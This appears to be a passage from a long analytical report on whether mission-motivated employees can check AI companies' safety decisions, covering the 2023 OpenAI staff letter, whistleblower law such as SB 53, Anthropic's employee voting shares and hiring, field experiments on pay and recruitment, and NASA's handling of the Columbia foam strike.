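Officials in Washington have complained about the results, telling Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is partly fair, because a government that negotiates with a chief executive needs to know that the company will keep its side of the bargain. It is less persuasive as an objection to the researchers' views, because any successful challenge to a company's policy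 will make the company look inconsistent, whether the old policy was good or bad. The researchers' influence also raises a question of legitimacy, since the public did not choose them any more than it chose the executives.

### The letter of November 2023

In the best-known case of staff using their leverage at an AI company, they helped a chief executive defeat his board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, they said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and then resign. The employees said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs.

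This letter fits poorly with the idea that mission-motivated staff are a safety check. The board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. Its power to dismiss the chief executive was the company's strongest internal check, and the staff made that power unusable.

Employees had several reasons to sign that had nothing to do with safety. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Many were loyal to Altman, who had hired them or backed their work. They also had little reason to trust directors who had removed a successful leader without explaining why. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who hadn't would have stood out.

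Money, loyalty and distrust of the board all gave staff reasons to sign, so a signature is very weak evidence of how much a person cared about safety. The leaders of the staff who worried about safety acted no differently from the rest. Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Jan Leike, had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter against that decision. Leike also called for the board to resign, but left six months later complaining about safety, so a person could support Altman's return without being satisfied with how he ran the company.

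Someone who cared only about the mission could also have signed the letter. The alternative to Altman's return seemed to be that most of OpenAI's researchers would move to Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit board over it, and someone who thought the technology dangerous might well have preferred that they stay. Both sides were appealing to the same sentence in OpenAI's charter. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The signers took this as proof that the directors were unfit for their job. A director could have replied that a charity set up to protect humanity ought to be willing to close a company that endangers it.

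It is also unclear how much safety concerns motivated the board. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the summary separates trust from safety too sharply, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it.

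Staff who push for a change that would leave them worse off, as slower development probably would, give better evidence that they are acting for the mission than staff who sign a letter that also protects their money.

### Public attention

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all the signatories still at OpenAI. The group was too small to threaten to stop a company's work, but its members knew things that outsiders did not. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent computer scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

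The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use contracts to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

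OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms the month before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that change. Its clearest contribution was the argument that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. An engineer who discovered that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon might have had no offence to report. Legislators later addressed this gap, although California's failed bill SB 1047 had included whistleblower protections before the letter appeared.

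In July 2026 a much larger group supported a petition on "pacing the frontier," which called for slower automation of AI development. According to Curi, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed it. Other counts exceed 1,300, perhaps because more people had signed by the time they were made.

The petition's effect on policy is hard to separate from the effect of events. Anthropic has adopted some of the petition's language. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but that the rest of the programme has to apply to the whole industry. The company took much the same position when it rewrote its pause commitment in February. A petition signed by employees of several rivals can help with this reluctance to act alone in a way that a protest at one company cannot. If researchers at every leading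 company want a slower pace, each chief executive has a little less reason to fear that the others will refuse to slow down.

Staff who attract public attention by objecting also identify themselves to their managers as objectors, and the attention usually fades long before their careers end.

### Dismissal and the law

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent is limited.

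The company's statement would fit two different situations. A business whose models could help criminals or hostile governments has good reason to dismiss people who are careless with its secrets, and a safety-minded colleague might agree with the decision. But a confidentiality rule can also give managers a lawful reason to remove somebody they find troublesome, particularly since a warning about a dangerous model nearly always includes confidential information. Other employees cannot tell from the statement which of these happened, and the cautious ones may keep quiet either way.

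Legal protection should make that guess matter less. California's main law on the subject, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

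The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the kinds of incident it lists count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting with little human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The table applies these limits to some invented cases.

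| Report | Does SB 53 protect it? |
| --- | --- |
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Yes, given reasonable cause |
| The same tester tells a journalist | No |
| An engineer who trains models, with no safety duties, tells the attorney general | No, though other laws may apply |
| A safety tester tells a manager that the company's strategy is speeding up a dangerous race | Probably not, because the danger is too general |

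The last case matters because objections to a change of mission are usually of this kind. Coxon and Zarkesh both objected to the direction of the industry or of their company, and neither complaint depended on a particular dangerous model. The law is much better suited to an employee who finds a hazard than to one who thinks the company is heading in the wrong direction.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If OpenAI had dismissed a protected whistleblower, it would have needed evidence such as its dismissal of other people who handled information in the same way, not just a statement that it had lost trust in the employee.

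SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. Anthropic voluntarily promises anonymous reporting and quarterly updates in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can rewrite that policy, unlike a statute.

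Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. The bill would cover employees, former employees and contractors, whatever their duties, and protect reports about a substantial and specific danger even where nobody has broken a law. Someone who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not sign these rights away. If the present Congress does not pass the bill, it lapses on 3 January 2027 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

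Even a good law protects an employee from only some of the consequences of objecting. A court may restore someone's job after a year or two, but by then the model they were worried about will be old, and the court cannot make colleagues trust them. The law probably does more good by making managers hesitate before they retaliate.

### Employee votes at Anthropic

None of these forms of pressure gives employees a formal say in decisions, but Anthropic's listing introduced something closer to one. According to its registration statement, the company would create a special class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the seven co-founders. The shares have no economic rights and, in Anthropic's words, carry a vote "only on certain limited matters." The company planned to authorise them when its share offering closed, and the offering closed in November.

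The prospectus cover does not name the matters on which employees can vote. A month before the filing, Business Standard relayed a report that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). Popular AI describes employees as voting on "specified protections" (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving employees a say in the most important question, because they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

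Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. A single share, known as Class F, gives the founders a majority of that general vote, which lets them choose only those three directors.

Ordinary shares give employees little influence over that vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of anything. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share. Its votes then split the same way as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

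Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The writer presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in an agreement Anthropic had not published at the time.

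If Mowshowitz is right, employees can now protect the trust, because the founders would need their support to overrule it, but they can also help the founders remove it as an obstacle. The events of November 2023 suggest that the second possibility is serious. OpenAI's employees had no vote, yet they defeated their board after several days of threats. Staff who trusted their founders and distrusted a trustee could do the same by voting, without risking their jobs.

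The result of such a vote would depend heavily on the threshold and on how votes are distributed. If 60% of votes backed the founders and 40% backed the trust's decision, the founders would win under a simple majority rule but lose if they needed two-thirds. If each employee has one vote, people who joined in the past year could make up about half of the electorate at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Weighting votes by length of service would give more influence to staff who remember the original pause commitment.

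Employees' ordinary shares may give them another source of power. According to Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the trust agreement lets outside shareholders go to court to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share have their own rights to enforce those terms.

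Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so 10% would cost roughly $140 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Few investors could assemble that much stock, but employees held about $232 billion worth at the same price. If enough of those shares can already vote, staff acting together could meet the 10% threshold. This is a remote possibility in practice, because they would have to keep the shares for at least a year, just as the limits on selling them expire, and agree to spend that time in a lawsuit against their own employer.

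Class E also does not amount to a vote on whether to release a model. Sharma notes that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether the resulting plans are acceptable. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other developers already create. An employee who wants to stop a release still has to persuade one of these people.

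### If AI does more of the research

The influence that Curi describes depends on a shortage of people who can build better models, which AI may relieve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

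According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

More automation does not immediately reduce researchers' leverage. Suppose a new model takes 2,000 researcher-weeks of work, which 50 researchers finish in 40 weeks, and ten of them threaten to resign over a safety decision. The table shows the delay they could cause as AI takes over more of the work, assuming the AI's share adds no time.

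| Work done by AI | Time with 50 researchers | Time with 40 researchers | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 weeks | 50 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Three-quarters | 10 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| All | Depends on the AI | The same | None |

When AI does three-quarters of the work, the delay is shorter but still lengthens the project by a quarter. If rivals have also become four times as fast, falling behind by two and a half weeks may be as damaging as ten weeks used to be. The researchers keep their leverage as long as some essential part of the work needs them, then lose it quite suddenly. METR's estimate of a doubling in speed suggests that Anthropic was still somewhere in the middle of this process in October 2026.

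The company may instead use automation to employ fewer researchers. With AI doing three-quarters of the work, 13 researchers could finish a model in the original 40 weeks. Each would be very hard to replace, but managers would decide whom to keep and might prefer people who agree with them. Protests that depend on numbers would weaken first, since a letter from 4,000 employees requires an employer with many thousands of them.

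Automation also weakens one person's threat to resign. In the earlier example, that threat could protect a safety review because losing the researcher would cost the company $15 million, more than the $10 million it would gain by skipping the review. If AI could cover for her well enough to reduce that loss to $8 million, the company would skip the review even if it were certain that she would leave.

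Researchers who expect their leverage to shrink have reason to use it while they can to secure something more durable. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer citizens the vote because promises of better treatment made under threat of revolution would be worthless once the threat had passed, whereas the right to vote would remain. A manager's promise to listen may likewise not outlast the shortage of researchers. A whistleblower law, an outside auditor with a right of access or a vote with a fixed threshold could, although employees keep a Class E vote only if the company still employs them and does not change the terms.

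These protections also depend on someone noticing a problem. A researcher who runs an experiment personally may see an odd result and investigate, but one who supervises dozens of AI agents and reads their summaries will miss whatever the summaries leave out, and may have nothing specific enough to report under SB 53.

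## Who is hired after the change

A change of mission also affects who joins an organisation. In a fast-growing company, newcomers may soon outnumber the people who remember the old mission.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's character comes from the people in it, and that a three-step cycle makes its members more alike. People apply to organisations where they expect to fit in (*attraction*), the organisation chooses applicants who seem to suit it (*selection*), and those who turn out not to fit leave (*attrition*).

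A change of mission affects these steps at different speeds. If the free clinic announces that it will favour insured patients, a nurse who wants to treat the poor can decide that same week not to apply. The old staff still conduct the interviews and may keep looking for people like themselves for a while, but they will find fewer. Existing nurses may take months or years to leave. Once newcomers start interviewing, they will tend to choose people who like the new mission.

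Higher pay attracts people who would not have come for the mission alone, and it gives interviewers more applicants to choose from. Employees who no longer fit also have more reason to stay, so fewer of them leave.

It is uncertain how strongly people sort themselves this way. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment in which participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but not in any of the other needs measured. This is weak support for Schneider, although such general needs may matter less to an applicant than a cause does.

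### When higher pay puts off committed applicants

Three field experiments tested how pay or career prospects affect who applies for work with a public purpose. The jobs were all newly created, so no existing mission changed, but the experiments show how better rewards affect who applies and who is selected.

In 2012 BRAC, one of the world's largest non-governmental organisations, was recruiting women in Ugandan villages as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households, give health advice and check on mothers before and after birth. BRAC pays them no wage, but they earn a profit by selling goods such as soap, salt and painkillers. Because their earnings vary widely, Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, could change how lucrative the job looked without telling anyone anything false.

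Deserranno randomly assigned each of 315 villages one of three leaflets. The first listed the highest monthly earnings of existing promoters, 200,000 Ugandan shillings (about $59). The second listed the average, 30,000 shillings, and the third listed the lowest, 7,000 shillings (about $2).

The high figure attracted about three applicants for each post, compared with two for the low one. But seeing the high figure made women who had already volunteered in health care 36% less likely to apply, and women who had never done so three times as likely. BRAC then chose one applicant in each village, and the difference persisted among those it chose. When Deserranno gave the new promoters a chance to donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the high figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the low one.

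To find out why, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to about 6,800 women in other villages and asked half of them what they thought of the job. About 40% of those who saw the low figure thought promoters worked mainly to earn money, compared with about 47% of those who saw the high one. BRAC was new to these villages, so the women had to guess what the job was for, and some used the pay as a clue.

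Over two years, promoters recruited with the high figure were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out than those recruited with the low one. They also carried out fewer checks on mothers. Some were probably disappointed, because few promoters earn close to 200,000 shillings. The gap in dropout shrank by 40% when Deserranno accounted for how *prosocial* the women were, meaning how much they cared about benefiting others. Disappointment may explain much of the rest. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), the published version of the study, Deserranno still concludes that the most socially motivated recruits stay longer and perform better.

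As a result, BRAC's recruitment now presents the job more as volunteering and puts less emphasis on the earnings, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

### When better rewards attract better applicants

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found no such loss in an experiment in Mexico. In 2011 the federal government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others.

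More than 2,200 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those at the low-wage sites. On average, they also solved half a puzzle more on a 12-puzzle reasoning test and scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service, which covers topics such as compassion and social justice. The higher wage also made recruitment easier. Of the people selected for a first offer, 58% took the job at the higher wage, compared with 43% at the lower wage.

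Other signs of motivation were mixed. Applicants at the high-wage sites were about as likely as those at the low-wage sites to have volunteered in the past year, but 51% had done charity work, compared with 60% at the low-wage sites. Applicants had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted a job, although they had signed a statement that their answers were accurate. The results suggest that higher pay did no clear harm to motivation, but the exam could not measure how the agents would later work.

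Dal Bó and colleagues explain how higher pay can attract applicants who are both more able and more motivated. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Carl, all three engineers could earn the same elsewhere, so a higher wage brought in people who cared less. Suppose instead that people with better outside options also tend to care more about the mission:

| | Could earn elsewhere | Value of the mission | Lowest pay they accept |
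| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Emil | $150,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Farah | $220,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |

At a salary of $100,000, only Dina applies. At $150,000 all three do, and the average value applicants place on the mission rises from $10,000 to about $37,000. This happens because, across the three people, what they could earn elsewhere rises faster than the value they place on the mission. If ability and motivation are unrelated in the population, the same model predicts that higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation.

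In Zambia, the effect depended on who chose among the applicants. In 2010 the government created a civil-service post for village health workers, to replace volunteers recruited by charities and churches. Officials feared that a career in government would attract people with little attachment to their villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). One read "Want to serve your community?" The other advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed the more senior medical jobs that recruits might reach.

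Ashraf and colleagues collected exam results for the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview. They measured prosociality by asking whether applicants expected to stay in the community and how far they saw its interests as their own. Applicants who had seen the career poster had better exam results and were slightly less prosocial on average, though the difference in prosociality could have been due to chance.

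A local panel in each community then chose two people. The table compares the panels' choices with the typical result of picking applicants at random.

| | Community poster | Career poster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam score, random choice | 23.1 | 24.9 |
| Exam score, panel's choice | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Prosociality, random choice | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Prosociality, panel's choice | 2.55 | 2.55 |

With random selection, the career poster would have produced health workers who were more able but a little less prosocial. The panels removed the difference in prosociality by giving most weight to exam results, because the strongest candidates were equally prosocial whichever poster they had seen. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people could do well in other work, so they apply to be village health workers only if they care about the village.

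All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about their career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied. Over 18 months, those recruited with the career poster visited 29% more households than the others. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. These recruits were no more likely to leave. Differences in measured traits explained less than half of the gap in visits, so the career poster must also have attracted people who were better in ways that the exams and questionnaires did not measure.

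### Why the results differ

Deserranno's explanation is that applicants infer less about a job from its pay when they already know the employer. Applicants in Mexico and Zambia knew what a government post was. In contrast, BRAC was unfamiliar, and its job combined health visits with selling, so high pay suggested that selling was the priority.

The range of talent also differed. The Ugandan women had similar levels of education and income, so a higher figure could do little to attract more able people. In Zambia and Mexico it could attract them, and the most able applicants in both countries seem to have been at least as motivated as the rest.

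The Zambian panels also had more choice than BRAC's recruiting officers. They interviewed nearly five applicants per post, while BRAC's officers had two or three. Three of the five members of each Zambian panel came from the neighbourhood health committee, so they may well have known some applicants personally. An employer can accept a less committed pool of applicants if it has many to choose from and reliable information about them.

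Finally, the offers differed greatly in size. The Mexican government raised pay by a third, while the highest figure on a Ugandan leaflet was almost 30 times the lowest. The Zambian poster did not mention pay.

An organisation that changes its goals and raises its pay at the same time may put itself in BRAC's position. Applicants who knew what it used to stand for can no longer be sure, so they look to the large salary for a sign of what it stands for now. Committed people would then have two reasons not to apply: the new goals and what the salary seems to reveal about them.

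The encouraging result from Zambia does not extend to a company that pays as well as any of its rivals. Able applicants in Zambia were committed because they were giving up good alternatives. The company's most able applicants give up nothing by joining, so their ability does not suggest that they care.

### Hiring people who can be trained

An employer that can teach recruits its mission may not need to hire people who already share it. Battilana and Dorado studied this possibility at two Bolivian lenders, Banco Solidario and Caja Los Andes, in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). Both lenders pioneered commercial microfinance, making small loans to poor people at a profit. Staff had to act as both social workers and bankers, and in the early days hardly anyone had done such work before.

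One of the two lenders recruited people with existing commitments, and the other recruited people it could train. Experienced recruits bring useful skills, but they may disagree about what the organisation is for. If a market trader falls behind on a loan, a social worker may want to give her more time and a banker may want to collect. According to SSIR's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor*, neither the politically radical social workers nor the white-collar bankers had expected to end up in such a job.

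Battilana and Dorado concluded that an organisation with two purposes needs a shared identity that balances them, since staff may otherwise split into camps. They found that hiring and training were the crucial early ways to create that identity, but that both had limits. The study covered two lenders in one country, which is a small basis for a general rule. Still, the finding is relevant to AI companies, which also ask their staff to serve both a public and a commercial purpose.

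Training recruits to share an organisation's mission is less reassuring when that mission may change. Recruits who learn the mission from their managers will learn whatever version the managers currently hold, and will have no earlier version to compare it with. A recruit who arrives with firm views about AI safety is harder to manage but more likely to notice when the company moves away from those views.

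New recruits also learn from their colleagues, as in Besley and Ghatak's 2023 model. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) presents a related, earlier model in which they do so because motivated and selfish workers end up on the same teams.

Suppose a newcomer joins five colleagues picked at random and adopts the attitude of the majority. If 80% of the staff are motivated by the mission, the chance that most of the five are motivated by it is 94%. If only 35% are, the chance falls to 24%. A company that relies on its culture to shape recruits may therefore lose that influence quite suddenly as the share of motivated staff falls.

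### How growth dilutes a workforce

An invented example shows how quickly that share can fall. A company has 500 staff, of whom 80%, or 400, are motivated by its mission. It grows to 5,000, and 30% of its new recruits are motivated. If nobody leaves, the motivated share becomes

(400 + 0.3 × 4,500) / 5,000 = 35%

Now suppose 100 of the original 400 leave in protest and the company replaces them with ordinary recruits, 30 of whom are motivated. The table adds two cases for comparison.

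| | Total staff | Motivated staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Grows, nobody leaves | 5,000 | 1,750 | 35% |
| Grows, 100 motivated staff leave | 5,000 | 1,680 | 33.6% |
| Grows, all 400 leave | 5,000 | 1,470 | 29.4% |
| Does not grow, 100 leave | 500 | 330 | 66% |

Growth reduces the share by 45 percentage points, and the 100 resignations reduce it by only another 1.4 points. In a company that stayed at 500 people, the same resignations would reduce it by 14 points. The resignations would get the news coverage in either case, but at the growing company, hiring changes the make-up of the staff far more than the resignations do.

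Schneider's account suggests that dilution can compound, because a staff with a smaller share of motivated people does the next round of hiring. Suppose 80% of the company's 500 staff are motivated, and it doubles in size three times, to 4,000. If 40% of recruits are always motivated, the share ends at 45%. If the motivated share among recruits is instead always half that of the existing staff, it falls from 40% in the first round to 30% and then 22.5%, and the company's overall share ends at about 34%.

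Motivated staff can remain as strong a check on managers even when their share of the workforce falls. In the example without departures, their number grows from 400 to 1,750, so they can review more models and more of them can sign a protest letter. Their share matters more where decisions require a majority, as in a vote, or where they influence how newcomers behave.

Where the motivated people work can matter more than either figure. Suppose ten of the original 400 are the only people who examine models before release. If all ten resign and the company replaces them with ordinary recruits, the motivated share of the whole company falls by 0.14 percentage points, but the number of motivated reviewers falls from ten to three. The loss is greater still if the ten had enough standing to make a chief executive listen.

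### Anthropic's growth

Reports of Anthropic's size are hard to reconcile. In late August 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported more than 2,500 employees. Three months later, Nolan reported more than 5,000. The company was advertising only a little over 500 jobs in August, so it is unlikely to have hired 2,500 people in between, and the earlier figure was probably out of date. If one investor's estimate is right that half the staff had been there for less than about nine months, the earlier figure would fit the start of the year better.

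Newcomers make up a large part of Anthropic's staff. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its staff are there for the mission, so the percentages in the invented example are not estimates for Anthropic.

Anthropic's job openings give some idea of how its staff are changing. According to Fore, about 90 of the openings in August were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. The company cannot fill a sales department from the AI safety community, which supplied most of its early employees, though a salesperson may still care a great deal about the dangers of AI.

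The company also cannot use low pay to identify applicants who care about the mission. Fore reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares. Dario Amodei's reported concern about recruits who come for the money is reasonable at those salaries. Bernstein found that newly listed companies bring in new inventors, which suggests that the stock-market listing may add to the turnover.

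### What the culture interview can reveal

Anthropic screens for motivation mainly through a culture interview, which every candidate has with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios they remembered being asked how they would feel if the company one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Other applicants recalled a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic gives interviewers suggested questions but not a full script.

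The question about the stock seems to be newer than the culture interview. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day. Two former employees told Axios that these interviews did not originally include the question, and posts on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Anthropic may have added it as its shares became valuable enough to attract people who wanted to join just for the stock, though Axios does not establish why.

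An answer to this question reveals less than accepting low pay does, because saying the right thing costs somebody like Carl almost nothing.

Some candidates also spend more than $4,000 on private coaching or mock interviews to get into the top AI companies. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells such preparation, told Bloomberg that the expense makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. Much of this coaching is presumably about technical skills, but the question about the stock is now public, so anyone can rehearse an answer to it.

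Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are motivated by the mission, and 90% of them pass the culture interview. Without coaching, 30% of the others pass too. That means 27 motivated and 21 unmotivated applicants pass, so 56% of those who pass are motivated. If coaching raises the pass rate of the unmotivated to 80%, 56 of them pass, and the motivated share drops to 33%, hardly better than the 30% expected from choosing at random.

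The interview could deter people the organisation should want to hire. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer." This is an anonymous account of someone else's reaction, and the interviewer may have had other reasons for it. Still, a person can dislike losing money and support the decision that caused the loss. If interviewers prefer candidates who deny any regret, they will favour people who tell their superiors what they want to hear and who are poorly suited to reporting hazards.

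Asking the question may be useful even if the answers are unreliable. It warns candidates that the company might sacrifice the value of their shares, which could discourage a few who care only about money. Those who join could also remind managers of that warning if a safety decision ever threatened the share price.

Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay helps screen for commitment, but only among the candidates whom competitors want most. For example, an engineer who accepts $400,000 from Anthropic over a rival offer of $600,000 gives up $200,000 a year, which is some evidence of commitment, or at least of optimism about the shares. Accepting the same offer is no evidence of either if the best rival offer is $300,000.

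Applicants' past actions may be a better guide than what they say. In Uganda, promoters who had previously volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to drop out, and a recruit cannot build a record of volunteering in the week before an interview. Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it, but the interviewers hear only the candidate's version. A former colleague who saw the candidate report an unwelcome problem would be a more reliable source. The Zambian panels may have had this kind of information because they included local members.

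Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but by 28 November its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan. This began a test of recruits' motives like the one in the interview, but less expensive. Recruits who came mainly for the shares now have less reason to be there, while the mission has not changed. If they respond as the disappointed promoters in Uganda did, some will leave, and the proportion of mission-motivated staff could rise a little without Anthropic changing how it hires.

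## What happened to safety checks at NASA and Boeing when priorities changed

Experiments and personnel records show how people respond when an organisation's goals change, but not whether a safety check then fails. Accident investigators are better placed to find that out because they can read emails and meeting notes, and trace a warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who rejected it.

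American investigators examined safety checks at NASA and Boeing after two disasters. NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both organisations employed engineers who cared a great deal about flight. Both had kept their stated purpose, but their managers had come under growing pressure over cost and schedule.

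### NASA's shrinking workforce and its fixed date

NASA lost its strongest argument for public funding when the Cold War ended, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). The agency kept its ambitions and tried to fund them by becoming more efficient. Over about a decade, the shuttle programme lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees in it fell by more than half, to 1,718. NASA transferred much of the safety and inspection work to a contractor, cut compulsory inspections by more than half and froze hiring for most of the 1990s.

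Some senior people objected. In 1995 José Garcia, an engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton about plans to stop government engineers from cross-checking the contractor's work. He called the plans the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA signed the contract the next year. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, argued that moving its management to Houston would restore a flawed arrangement from before *Challenger*. NASA's administrator listened to his objections several times but moved the management anyway, and O'Connor resigned.

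Roy Bridges, director of Kennedy Space Center, threatened to resign over cuts that affected safety staff. NASA stopped cutting in 2000 and began to hire again, but the board attributes this to studies showing that staff were overworked, so it is unclear whether the threat helped.

NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could build the International Space Station on time, so it committed to launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. After delays in 2002, it had to fit ten flights into less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the date, but their staff said there was, and the board agreed with the staff.

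### Three requests for photographs

About 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam the size of a large cooler hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day but could not see the damage. One camera that might have shown it was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the board traced three separate requests:

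- On the second day of the flight, the head of the group that reviews launch film asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On the sixth day, a manager at the contractor asked the head of shuttle integration in Houston.
- Later that day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering manager. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

The first two requests led managers to contact the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for photographs, and none did. She did not ask the engineers analysing the impact, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it.

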